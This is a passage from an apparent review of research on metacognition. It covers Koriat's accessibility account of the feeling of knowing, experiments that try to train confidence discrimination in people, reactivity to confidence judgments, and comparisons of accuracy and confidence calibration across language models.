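The feeling of knowing therefore predicts more than performance on multiple-choice tests, although it does not predict any of these results well. A gamma of 0.28 means that the feeling predicts the correct order in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The differences between tests are too small for these experiments to confirm. Students whose feelings predicted one test well were no better than others at predicting the other test, but with nine questions per test, chance variation could easily hide a general skill.

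### Detecting a memory or inferring it

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory, even when they cannot retrieve it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares it to a computer's directory, which shows whether a file exists without opening it. On this trace-access view, monitoring and retrieval are separate processes that act on the same memory, and one can work while the other fails. If so, it is at least easy to imagine training one without the other.

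Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, argues in his accessibility account that people find out whether they know something by trying to retrieve it, not by consulting a mental directory of what they know. They notice what comes to mind, such as a first letter, an image or a related name. The more that comes, and the more easily it comes, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People can't directly check whether these fragments are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

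Koriat argues that the feeling of knowing can be accurate because a person who has learned something usually retrieves correct pieces of it. He illustrates this with a simple rule that predicts success whenever any answer comes to mind. Suppose an answer comes to mind on 40 of 100 four-option questions, and the person later picks that answer on those 40 and guesses on the other 60. If 36 of the 40 answers are right, the person succeeds on 90% of the questions where the rule predicts success and 25% of the rest. If only 4 are right, the rates are 10% and 25%, so the person does worse on the questions that feel known. How well the rule works depends on the share of right answers among those that come to mind, not on the overall difficulty of the test, so a person who retrieves few answers can still have an accurate feeling of knowing.

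Earlier experiments could not separate the two accounts. In a 1973 experiment, people memorized three letters and then had to report three, guessing if necessary. The share of positive feelings of knowing rose from 32% when none of the letters was right to 73% when two were. But the experimenter had counted only correct letters, and both accounts predict that correct letters go with a stronger feeling. Koriat also objects to the common practice of asking about the feeling of knowing only after a wrong answer. This lets people know they were wrong, and it leaves out the cases in which they were right.

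### Letter strings

In Koriat's first experiment, 30 students each completed 40 trials. On each trial, they saw four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second and then named ink colours for 18 seconds. They then reported as many or as few of the letters as they liked, earning a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong. Finally, they estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that they would recognize the string, and tried to pick it out from eight options.

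| Letters reported | Mean feeling of knowing | Strings recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

The two accounts differ on how wrong letters affect the feeling of knowing. When Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two trials, a student reported four wrong letters, repeating the string from the previous trial. The feeling of knowing on those trials averaged 90.

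Even so, the feeling predicted recognition fairly well, with an average gamma of 0.55, because 89% of the reported letters were correct. The total number of letters a student reported correlated at 0.83 with the number of correct ones and not at all with the number of wrong ones. A student who only counted letters would have judged their own knowledge well on this task, even with no way to check whether the letters were correct.

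Students' feelings of knowing tracked correctness somewhat better than a count of the letters they reported would have. When they reported three letters, their average feeling of knowing was 65 if all three were right and 55 if any was wrong. Koriat attributes this difference to ease of retrieval, though a defender of the trace-access view could attribute it to the monitor. He tested his explanation in a second experiment with 24 students and five-letter strings. Students began reporting sooner when the letters were correct, and for the same number of letters, feeling of knowing was higher when they started quickly (43) than when they started slowly (39). Speed is therefore a usable cue to correctness, but a four-point effect may not explain the whole ten-point difference in the first experiment.

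If monitoring works in this way, good monitoring is partly a by-product of good memory. Consistent with this, the 16 students with the best recognition in Koriat's first experiment had an average gamma of 0.67, compared with 0.40 for the other 14. But people with good memories may differ from others in many ways, so an experiment that changes memory is stronger evidence. Nelson and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment of their own in which people learned some items until they had recalled them correctly once and others until they had done so four times. The correlation between feeling of knowing and later recognition was zero for items recalled once and 0.40 for items recalled four times. Extra study had improved monitoring although nobody had practised monitoring. Some of the gain may come from the measure, because people who know more make fewer lucky guesses, and lucky guesses lower gamma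 just as they lower AUROC.

### Questions that bring wrong answers to mind

The by-product should disappear when memory is misleading. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this with 95 general-knowledge questions, deliberately including many that people tend to get wrong. For each question, he measured the share of students who offered any answer and the share of those answers that were right. Fourteen of the 36 students answered "Who was the first Roman emperor?", but none gave the correct answer, Augustus. Only six students offered an answer for Bob Dylan's original surname, but all six correctly wrote Zimmerman.

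The students rated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. Their ratings averaged 95% after a right answer, 84% after a wrong one and 59% when they had no answer. On the 52 questions whose answers were mostly right, the ratings predicted test results well (gamma 0.69). On the 37 deceptive questions, whose answers were mostly wrong, the ratings were almost unrelated to the results (gamma −0.05). For the deceptive questions they rated higher, students' ratings averaged 94%, but they then chose correctly 31% of the time, barely better than guessing.

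The comparison is more telling when it includes only the students who had drawn a blank. Gamma was then 0.50 for the ordinary questions and still −0.05 for the deceptive ones. So the answers that came to other people's minds predicted whether a student's feeling of knowing would be accurate when that student had no answer. Koriat also compared two sets of questions whose answers were right equally often. On average, 25% of students gave an answer to a question in the first set, and 65% did in the second. Students who drew a blank had a stronger feeling of knowing for the second set, but their recognition of the correct answers did not differ reliably between the sets.

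In a second experiment, 30 new students heard each question and had five seconds to rate their chances of choosing the right answer from two options, without searching for the answer. For the ordinary and deceptive questions, the wrong option was a common mistake. Koriat matched these two types on how many answers they had drawn, and added 36 obscure questions that bring almost nothing to mind. The results below exclude the few cases in which a student thought of an answer within the five seconds.

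| Questions | Feeling of knowing | Recognized | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (answers mostly right) | 76% | 73% | 0.31 |
| Deceptive (answers mostly wrong) | 76% | 44% | −0.18 |
| Obscure (few answers) | 59% | 45% | 0.02 |

Students felt they knew the deceptive answers as well as the ordinary ones, although they recognized far fewer of the deceptive ones. They felt less sure of the obscure answers than of the deceptive ones, although they recognized the two about equally often. On the deceptive questions, 24 of the 30 students were more often wrong when their feeling of knowing was stronger.

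These results rule out a monitor that reliably detects the correct answer, but not every monitor. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may have stored Sydney as the answer, and a monitor could detect that memory. Nelson and colleagues list a "wrong referent" among the possible trace-access mechanisms. Koriat's third experiment gives slight evidence that people hold such memories. Eighteen students wrote down any letters, syllable counts or similar-sounding words that came to mind when they couldn't recall an answer. In 19 cases, a student later picked the wrong option and said it was the one they had been looking for. The fragments in these cases were 51% correct for the wrong answer and 31% correct for the right one.

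The third experiment also tested whether failed searches leave the fragments that the accessibility account requires. They left a few, an average of 0.38 per failed search on both ordinary and deceptive questions and 0.17 on obscure ones. Students who wrote down at least one fragment had a stronger feeling of knowing than those who wrote none (70% against 59%). But Koriat found little support for the prediction that the feeling is more accurate when the fragments are more accurate, possibly because there were so few fragments to score. His evidence for that prediction still depends on averages for whole questions.

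Koriat chose his questions to mislead people, so his results are better evidence of how the feeling of knowing arises than of how often it fails in daily life. They also show that a monitoring score depends on the questions as well as the person. The same students would seem good or bad at judging what they know, depending on which questions the experimenter picked.

Confidence in an answer already given behaves similarly. In an experiment that Koriat published in 1976, English speakers guessed the meanings of words in unfamiliar languages. They tended to be more confident when they chose the most popular translation, even on items where it was wrong. Koriat later developed this observation into a self-consistency theory, published in full in 2012. It holds that a person decides by bringing several considerations to mind and is confident to the extent that those considerations agree. Caziot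 and Mamassian (2021) defend a similar view of perception, in which confidence reflects how reliably a person would see the same thing again, whether or not they see it correctly. The corresponding signal in a language model is the consistency of its outputs.

### Predicting someone else's memory

If people judge their knowledge partly by how their search goes, someone watching the search should be able to make some of the same judgments. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) tested this in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* with 106 people, who each tried to answer general-knowledge questions and predicted which of the missed answers they would recognize. An observer who had watched the attempts also predicted which answers the person would recognize, as did a judge who knew virtually nothing about the person. The people themselves predicted most accurately, followed by the observers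 and then the judges.

The predictions of both the people and their observers were related to three visible signs: whether the person had given a wrong answer or none, how long they took to give up when they had none, and how plausible a wrong answer was. The people still predicted better than their observers, so they probably also used something an observer could not see. This could be Hart's monitor, but it could equally be the fragments in Koriat's account, such as a half-remembered name, which are also hidden from an observer.

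People can have private information about what they know and still predict their own performance less well than an outsider could. Nelson and colleagues report that the share of other people who could recall an answer predicted an individual's test results better than that individual's own feeling of knowing. An outsider can therefore predict well from a table of question difficulties, without any access to the person's mind. This makes accuracy alone poor evidence of self-knowledge. A better test is whether people can predict something about themselves that an equally informed outsider cannot.

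### Equal accuracy, different self-knowledge

Studies of brain damage show that people with equally good memories can differ in how well they monitor them, so monitoring is not just a by-product of memory. Shimamura and Squire (1986) studied patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia that follows long-term alcohol abuse and poor nutrition. According to the review *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, these patients had a less accurate feeling of knowing than other amnesic patients, although the two groups did equally well on recognition. Amnesia alone therefore does not explain the deficit. Korsakoff's syndrome also shrinks parts of the frontal lobes, and later studies found poor monitoring of memory in patients who had frontal damage but no amnesia.

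Brain damage can also impair one kind of monitoring and spare another. The same review describes work by Schnyer and colleagues in which patients with damage low in the middle of the right frontal lobe had a less accurate feeling of knowing but intact confidence judgments. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, patients with damage at the front of the frontal lobes were worse at monitoring their visual judgments but not their memory. A comparison group with temporal-lobe damage had poor delayed recall. On the recognition and visual tasks, these patients performed about as well as healthy people, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, though real differences may not have reached significance in this group.

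Matching the groups on accuracy avoids the main flaw of AUROC and gamma, but it does not show whether Hart or Koriat is right. A trace-access theorist would say that Korsakoff's syndrome damages the monitor. But patients who recognize the same number of answers may differ in what comes to mind when recall fails. Korsakoff patients might retrieve more wrong fragments, or they might retrieve the same fragments and use them less well. Asking patients to write down their fragments, as Koriat's students did, could help distinguish these explanations. Under all of them, monitoring depends on something that a recognition score doesn't measure.

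Healthy people with the same accuracy also differ in how well they judge whether they are right. In *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011) showed 18 volunteers two brief displays of six striped patches. One display contained an odd patch, with higher contrast in one task and a different tilt in the other. The volunteers said which display contained the odd patch and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer made the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each wrong one, which kept everyone near 71% correct.

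Volunteers with a high AUROC in one task tended to have a high AUROC in the other, with a correlation of 0.71. The contrast or tilt they needed was uncorrelated across the tasks (0.05) and only weakly related to their AUROC within each task (0.15 and 0.09). Song and colleagues conclude that people have a general ability to monitor their visual judgments, independent of their visual skill.

Eighteen people are too few to establish independence, though. In a sample of that size, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true one of more than 0.5. The AUROC scores ran from 0.62 to 0.80, while an ideal observer at this accuracy would reach only about 0.67 if every trial were equally hard. The higher scores probably arose because difficulty kept changing, so volunteers could raise their scores by noticing which trials were easy. That is a cruder kind of self-knowledge than sensing which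 of two equally hard judgments was wrong.

### Raising confidence without raising accuracy

Other researchers have tried to change confidence directly while keeping accuracy constant. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) reviews more than 50 such studies of perception from the past 15 years and some earlier work on memory. In an early example, Tulving (1981) showed people a series of pictures and then asked which of two pictures, one from the series and one new, they had seen. People were more accurate but less confident when the new picture resembled the correct one than when it resembled some other picture from the series.

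To change people's confidence without changing their accuracy, perception researchers most often strengthen the evidence for both options. In one experiment, people saw left-tilted and right-tilted stripes laid over each other and judged which had more contrast. They were more confident when both sets had high contrast, but no more accurate. Other methods do not change the image. People are more confident in a judgment when the trial before it was easy than when it was hard, even if that trial involved a different task. In another study, researchers told randomly chosen participants during practice that they were doing better or worse than others. This feedback changed their later confidence but not their accuracy.

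Rahnev shows by simulation that a popular explanation of confidence can give absurd results. The explanation is that people base their confidence on the evidence for the option they chose and ignore the evidence against it. Suppose someone must say which of two circles holds more dots, with 100 and 80 dots in the easy pair and 100 and 99 in the hard pair. With realistic noise, accuracy is 83% for the easy pair and 52% for the hard one. A person who considered only the circle they chose would report high confidence on 27% of the easy trials and 43% of the hard ones, whereas real people are more confident on the easy trials.

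Rahnev favours another explanation, variance neglect, in which people don't fully adjust for how noisy their evidence is. In signal detection theory, the evidence for each of two options follows a bell curve. If the curves are centred at −1 and +1 with a spread of 1, accuracy is 84%, and a person who reports high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than 2 units from zero does so on 16% of trials. If the distance between the centres and the spread both double, accuracy is still 84%, but the same rule gives high confidence on 52% of trials. Shekhar and Rahnev found a similar pattern in three kinds of artificial neural network. Stronger images raised the networks' confidence but not their accuracy, and the internal evidence for those images was more variable.

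Doubling the evidence in this way changes calibration but not discrimination within each condition. Discrimination suffers only when the two kinds of trial are mixed, because people can then be more confident in a wrong answer about a strong image than in a right answer about a weak one. Rahnev therefore warns against treating these dissociations as evidence of metacognitive inefficiency, a term he reserves for faults within one condition. For the same reason, an experiment that raises confidence without changing accuracy does not show that people's ability to tell whether they are right can change independently of their accuracy.

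Some studies of brain stimulation come closer to showing this. Magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex during a task have lowered or raised average confidence, depending on the type of pulse, without affecting accuracy. Suppressing the area before the task typically changed neither average accuracy nor average confidence, but it often changed discrimination, which is how closely confidence follows accuracy from one trial to the next.

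Lesion and stimulation studies are evidence that monitoring has its own mechanisms, but this does not guarantee that it can be trained separately from memory. The two abilities could depend on different brain regions and still improve only together, if the quality of a healthy person's memories limits their monitoring. They could also share every region and respond to different kinds of practice. Koriat's account allows monitoring to improve in two ways. People can learn the material better, so that more of what comes to mind is correct, or they can train self-knowledge itself by learning to interpret cues such as retrieval speed more skilfully.

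## Attempts to train confidence in people

If people can learn to interpret cues such as retrieval speed better, feedback on their confidence should teach them to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Psychologists have tried to teach this since at least the 1950s, with mixed results. Confidence tends to look more informative when accuracy rises, and many early experiments did not hold accuracy constant. Some also had no comparison group with equally engaging feedback. In one of them, people who received feedback on their confidence reported much more enthusiasm for the experiment, so motivation alone could explain their gains.

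### Paying people for accurate confidence

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid both problems. They recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and analysed the results of 61 who completed ten sessions over several weeks. In a perception task, participants saw two images and chose the one with brighter lines. In a memory task, they studied a set of images, then chose which of two they had seen before. Each task had one version with words and one with abstract shapes. After every answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high).

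The first and last sessions tested everyone on all four versions without feedback. The eight sessions in between, of 270 trials each, trained only the perception task, with either words or shapes. A computer kept accuracy near 75% by dimming the images after several right answers and brightening them after a wrong one. Participants received points after every 27 trials. For 29 of them, the points depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score. The other 32 earned points for the difficulty they reached, because the computer held their accuracy fixed. Carpenter and colleagues matched the typical number of points between the groups and gave out cash bonuses almost at random, so both groups earned about $41 on average.

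Neither group's d′ changed. The matching score rose in the group rewarded for confidence and fell in the comparison group. Carpenter and colleagues then tested whether the gain was confined to the trained images or the trained task, using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The data were about eight times more probable if the gain was the same for trained and untrained images than if it differed, and ten times more probable if it was the same for the trained task and the memory task.

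The matching score can rise because discrimination improves or because people choose a better overall level of confidence. Both seemed to happen. In the rewarded group, average confidence and metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) both rose. Efficiency did not change reliably in the comparison group, and a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The evidence for transfer to memory was weaker when efficiency and confidence level were analyzed separately, and it was inconclusive for both.

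Confidence jumped in the first training session and then stayed level, while efficiency appeared to climb more slowly. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that people first learned to use the top of the scale and then learned to reserve it for right answers. To check whether the first step alone could explain the result, they simulated shifting participants' original ratings upwards. This improved the matching score but lowered efficiency.

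Taken at face value, this experiment comes close to showing that self-knowledge can be trained separately, because discrimination improved while accuracy stayed the same. It is less clear whether attending to confidence slowed perceptual learning. By the last session, the comparison group could do the task with dimmer images than before, but the improvement in the group rewarded for confidence was too small to be reliable. The difference between the groups was not reliable either (p = 0.08).

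### A replication that found no gain

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, objected to two features of the design. First, the points began only in the second session, and earlier research had found that the prospect of a reward raises confidence whether or not people perform better. Second, the meaning of the confidence scale changed between sessions. In the first session, nobody told participants which probabilities the four ratings stood for. A blind guess between two images is right half the time, so "very low confidence" would naturally mean 50%. In the second session, the points were calculated as if it meant 0%, which is certainty that the chosen image is wrong.

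The table shows how this choice affects the average score of a hypothetical person who is right 75% of the time, can't tell which answers are right, and gives the same rating every time. It compares the original scale with the one Rouy and colleagues used in their replication, which starts at 50%.

| Rating | Original meaning | Average score | Meaning in replication | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
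| 1 (very low) | 0% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 (low) | 33% | 0.64 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 3 (high) | 67% | 0.81 | 83% | 0.81 |
| 4 (very high) | 100% | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |

On the original scale, rating every answer 3 instead of 2 raises the score from 0.64 to 0.81 and requires no self-knowledge. Much of the gain in the matching score could therefore come from learning what the ratings meant. This would also explain why the gain transferred so easily to memory, since the same rule for using the scale works in any two-choice task.

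The rise in efficiency is harder to explain this way, because efficiency is meant to be independent of overall confidence. Rouy and colleagues point out that the original reward gave people little reason to use the lower half of the scale. Someone who thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong always does better with a 3 or a 4 than with a 1 or a 2. People may find it easier to apply two levels consistently than four, and steadier ratings would raise measured efficiency even if people were no better at sensing their errors. Carpenter and colleagues' simulation does not rule this out, because it shifted existing ratings without making them steadier.

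The timing of the gains also fits this explanation. Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that the rewarded group had already gained in efficiency, relative to the comparison group, by the second session, with no reliable further gain after that. Average confidence rose abruptly between the last five trials of the first session and the first five of the second, before participants had earned points for a single block. But the evidence against later improvement was weak, because the data were only about three or four times more probable if the later sessions had no effect than if they had one.

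The team then repeated the experiment with both problems corrected. De Gardelle, Faivre and colleagues had argued in a plan registered in July 2020, *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, that these problems were enough to explain the original effect. The new participants earned points in all ten sessions, on the scale that started at 50%. The researchers planned to keep recruiting until the data were at least five times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. They reached that threshold at their first check, with 18 people. The data were about six times more probable if training had no effect on efficiency than if it had one, which Rouy and colleagues describe as moderate evidence.

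This replication also has weaknesses. All 18 people received the confidence reward, and Rouy and colleagues compared them with the original experiment's comparison group, whose first session was unrewarded. The new participants started with somewhat higher efficiency than the original rewarded group, perhaps by chance, and may have had little room to improve. They had been taught the scoring and had practiced with it before the first measurement, so anything they learned quickly from this would count as part of their starting level. The replication is therefore better evidence against the value of the eight practice sessions than against the value of explaining and rewarding accurate confidence.

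Stephen Fleming, the senior author of the original study, shared its materials and commented on a draft of the critique. The original team does not appear to have published a reply. That leaves one positive result with a plausible alternative explanation and one small negative result.

Both experiments also adjusted difficulty continuously, which can inflate measures of self-knowledge, as it probably did in Song and colleagues' experiment. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* reports that the inflation grows with the variation in difficulty. Every group went through the same kind of adjustment, so this would distort the comparison only if difficulty varied more in one group or session than in another.

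### Telling people whether they were right

People who receive points for a block of 27 trials can't tell from them which of their ratings were misplaced. To learn what a correct answer feels like, they would benefit more from hearing the result after each answer. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested answer-by-answer feedback in two experiments with 518 people in total.

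In the first experiment, 443 people judged whether a grid of 49 letters contained more Xs or more Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After each rating, about half of them saw the word "correct" or "wrong", and the others got no feedback. After 330 trials, everyone did a similar task with red and blue circles and no feedback. In the second experiment, 75 new people did the letter task for seven days, with 500 trials a day. Haddara and Rahnev analysed data from 60 of them, following rules set in advance.

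| Letter task, first experiment | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| Meta-d′ | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Spread of leanings towards X or O | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of d′ with average confidence | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Feedback improved neither perception nor discrimination. The estimate for efficiency is quite precise, making a benefit above about 0.06 hard to reconcile with the data. A week of feedback made no difference either. Everyone's d′ rose over the seven days, but no faster with feedback, and the data were more than eight times as probable if feedback did not raise meta-d′ as if it did.

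Feedback did change how people used their answers and ratings. People who tended to favor one letter began to do so less within the first 30 trials. Feedback also made people who were better at the task more confident than people who were worse at it, whereas performance and confidence were unrelated without feedback. Haddara and Rahnev call this better confidence calibration, but it is a looser measure than the one defined earlier. It compares people with each other, so it would not detect overconfidence that everyone shared. Neither change carried over to the coloured circles.

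Carpenter and colleagues' participants probably learned a rule for converting a feeling into a rating, which applies to any task, whereas the participants here probably learned that they were right about 80% of the time with letters, which is little help in judging their accuracy with colours. That would explain why this last result seems to conflict with the transfer to memory that Carpenter and colleagues reported.

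Haddara and Rahnev did not pay people for accurate confidence ratings, so combining such payment with feedback after every trial might still work. They also used only simple visual tasks. Even so, their participants could compare their confidence with the outcome up to 3,500 times, and the feedback did not improve their discrimination.

### The meta-analysis

In the meta-analysis *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues pooled 83 results from 46 articles with 5,618 participants and report that training improves metacognition by 0.585 standard deviations. Most of the results come from questionnaires and interviews in which people describe how they plan, check and regulate their thinking, so they can't be compared directly with the much less encouraging experiments above. A student can learn to describe good study habits better and still be unable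 to tell which exam answers are wrong.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and interviews | 35 | 0.63 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | 5 | 0.62 | 0.17 to 1.07 |
| Discrimination | 5 | 0.33 | −0.06 to 0.71 |
| Confidence level and response bias | 6 | 0.49 | 0.08 to 0.90 |

The efficiency figure is the most relevant, but it rests on five studies, and its interval runs from a slight effect to a very large one. Across all the studies, smaller ones tended to report larger effects, which often means that unsuccessful small studies went unpublished. When Zhai and colleagues corrected for this, the overall effect barely changed (to 0.571), but they note that no correction method is reliable.

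They also found that training with feedback worked better than training without it (0.87 against 0.39). That comparison uses only the questionnaire scores, so it does not contradict Haddara and Rahnev.

Results for meditation, which some psychologists expect to sharpen self-observation, are inconsistent. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment that found a benefit and a nine-month programme that had no effect on metacognition in perceptual tasks. In a third study, metacognitive efficiency fell among people who practised attending to bodily sensations.

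### Training perception and watching confidence

The converse experiment is to train people to answer better and measure what happens to their confidence. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, Zizlsperger, Kümmel and Haarmeier (2016) showed 30 people a field of moving dots, some of which drifted together in one of four directions. Participants named the direction and then bet 1 or 10 virtual points on their answer. After each trial, a running total showed whether they had won. They completed three blocks of 220 trials in one day. In two of the blocks they received weak electrical brain stimulation, but it had no detectable effect.

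In the first block, about 22% of the dots had to move together for people to reach a set level of accuracy. By the third, 15% was enough, an improvement of 28%. The share of dots that had to move together before people would bet high fell by a similar 32%. The AUROC of their bets was 0.78, 0.79 and 0.81 in the three blocks, a rise small enough to be due to chance. People saw the motion better and felt more confident, but the researchers could not show that they had become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

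This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. Thirty people are too few to rule out a small gain in discrimination. AUROC also depends on accuracy, and people would have become more accurate on the half of the trials that kept the same mixture of easy and hard displays throughout, so AUROC should have risen a little, as it did, even if efficiency stayed constant. The result is compatible with constant efficiency or a slight change in either direction.

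Zizlsperger and colleagues also checked whether good self-monitoring helps people learn, which would be another reason to train confidence. It did not seem to help, since people whose early bets separated right from wrong answers well improved no more than others. The people who saw worst at the start improved most.

Chen, Mundy and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Metacognitive Accuracy Improves With the Perceptual Learning*, kept accuracy steady by making the task harder as people improved. Over three days, their participants learned to tell faces apart by identity or by contrast. They improved at both, but their metacognitive accuracy improved only for contrast. Training people to answer better can therefore sometimes improve their judgment of when they are right, even when measured accuracy stays the same, and what they are learning seems to affect whether it does.

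The comparison group in Carpenter and colleagues' study received points for handling dimmer images and got better at it over thousands of trials. This training did no detectable harm to discrimination, since the group's efficiency did not change reliably. Their matching score got worse, however, meaning that their ratings fitted the researchers' scale less well by the end.

### Whether monitoring costs performance

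Monitoring might still interfere with the task, because people have limited attention. Researchers test this by asking only some participants to report their confidence. Psychologists call any resulting change in performance reactivity.

*Reporting confidence decreases response and change-of-mind accuracy in a perceptual decision task* reports three experiments in which people answered a visual question, waited, and then answered it again. People who rated their confidence while giving the first answer were generally less accurate. Those who rated it afterwards changed their minds less often, and their changes corrected fewer errors, so their second answers improved less than those of people who had only watched a blank screen. The researchers had expected confidence reports to help people catch their mistakes. They suggest that deliberate monitoring uses up resources the task needs.

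Other experiments have had different results. Lei and colleagues (2020) asked people whether orange or blue filled more of a rectangle, and found that those who reported their confidence were more accurate but slower, so they may simply have taken more care. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* cites eight earlier works in which confidence judgments affected decisions and two in which they did not.

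Some of these effects may have nothing to do with monitoring. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, asked people for ratings irrelevant to the task, and included the word "confident" in the question for one group. The word alone changed performance. When the researchers asked for real confidence ratings without using the word, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the wording reminds people of their beliefs about their own ability, and that reactivity does not require them to examine their answers.

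Research on learning is more extensive. A judgment of learning is a person's prediction, made while studying an item, of whether they will remember it later. *A meta-analysis and systematic review of reactivity to judgements of learning* (Double, Birney and Walker, 2018) found that making these judgments improved memory for lists of words and for pairs of related words, but not for unrelated pairs. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (Ingendahl, Halamish and Undorf, 2025) pooled 344 results from 15,079 adults, far more data than the earlier review. The judgments improved memory by 0.22 standard deviations overall and by 0.44 for related pairs, but worsened it by 0.09 for unrelated pairs. Ingendahl and colleagues also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so the true benefit is probably somewhat smaller.

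Monitoring helps people learn related pairs, which suggests that it does not always take attention away from learning. One explanation is that judging a pair makes people notice how its words are connected, which later helps them recall it. Another is that people who expect to forget the hard pairs concentrate on the easy ones. Ingendahl and colleagues found that no existing explanation fits all the results.

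Ingendahl (2025), in *On Reactivity to Immediate Judgments of Learning*, traced the memory impairment from these judgments to a change in how people study. The impairment disappeared when Ingendahl told participants which learning strategy to use. This suggests that making the judgments led people to use worse strategies, rather than using up the capacity they needed to memorize the material. Ingendahl also found that the judgments had no effect on memory for general-knowledge facts, which are closer to what students learn than word pairs are.

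The reactivity experiments measure the effect of asking people for judgments, not of training them to make better ones. Both groups in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment rated their confidence on every trial, so any harm to performance from giving ratings would have affected both. If giving judgments did worsen performance in the reactivity experiments, that would not show that skilled monitoring makes people less accurate. Monitoring might become less demanding with practice.

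### Level and discrimination

People's level of confidence is easy to change. In Carpenter and colleagues' study, participants raised their confidence within a few trials of learning how the points worked. In an experiment by Cortese and colleagues (2016), people raised or lowered their confidence with the help of feedback on their brain activity, while their accuracy stayed the same. Such changes improve calibration if they go in the right direction, but they may not last when the task changes.

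Nobody has shown convincingly that feedback on confidence improves people's discrimination. The best positive result was not reproduced in its one close replication, and the largest experiment found no benefit from feedback on answers. However, nearly all of this research used brief, faint or crowded images, which may give people few cues to learn. In Haddara and Rahnev's experiment, efficiency was already about 0.75, and the remaining shortfall may be due to random noise that practice would not remove.

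Memory offers more cues, including the speed and the fragments that Koriat studied. Yet none of these training experiments taught people which cues to use. They only told people how well they had done. Rouy and colleagues propose a more direct method, showing people how long they took over their right and wrong answers so that they can learn to treat a slow answer as a sign that it may be wrong.

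## Comparisons of accuracy and confidence across language models

Researchers can test whether accuracy and self-knowledge always improve together without training any models. They can ask many finished language models the same questions and compare each model's accuracy with its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the two always improved together, the most accurate model would also have the best discrimination.

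Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 102 variants of open-source models from nine families. Each variant had answered 10,000 six-option multiple-choice questions on each of five tasks, and Li and Steyvers took its confidence from the token probabilities of the options. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.84. Exceptions included three Llama variants with low accuracy but high AUROC.

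Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because lucky guesses lower AUROC even for a model that always knows when it is guessing. If such a model knows the answers to 20% of the questions and guesses the rest, it might have an accuracy of 33% and an AUROC of 0.80. If it knows 80% of the answers, those figures might rise to 83% and 0.98. The 102 variants also include models from one family that differ only in size or prompt format, so they are not all independent cases.

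Metacognitive efficiency corrects for most of the arithmetic dependence of confidence measures on task performance, and its own link with task performance looks much weaker. Servajean and Servajean asked three models whether sentences came from speech or writing. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the highest d′ but the lowest efficiency, 0.21 below GPT-5's. In the missing-"the" task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but the differences in efficiency were too small to be clearly meaningful.

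Li and Steyvers also showed that discrimination can matter more to a user than accuracy. They had 110 people judge which of four colours was most common in a display of moving dots. Each person then saw the answer and confidence of an artificial assistant, whose accuracy and AUROC the researchers had set, and could revise their own answer. People were right about 55% of the time on their own. With an assistant that was right 66% of the time, they reached 67% if its AUROC was 0.50 and 78% if it was 0.99. They also reached 78% with an assistant that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.99. Discrimination can matter more than accuracy only if people know something themselves, since someone who is purely guessing should always follow the more accurate assistant.

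### Four models and a corrected answer key

Cacioli asked four small open models 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from the TriviaQA collection and 3,000 from Natural Questions. He took confidence from token probabilities and measured its informativeness, the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that confidence removes. An earlier version of his study reported that on TriviaQA, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00 between accuracy and informativeness.

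Then he discovered the grading error described earlier, in which his program rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences. The table shows the results before and after he corrected the grades.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Informativeness, TriviaQA | Informativeness, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.292 → 0.300 | 0.140 → 0.145 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.328 → 0.206 | 0.243 → 0.085 |
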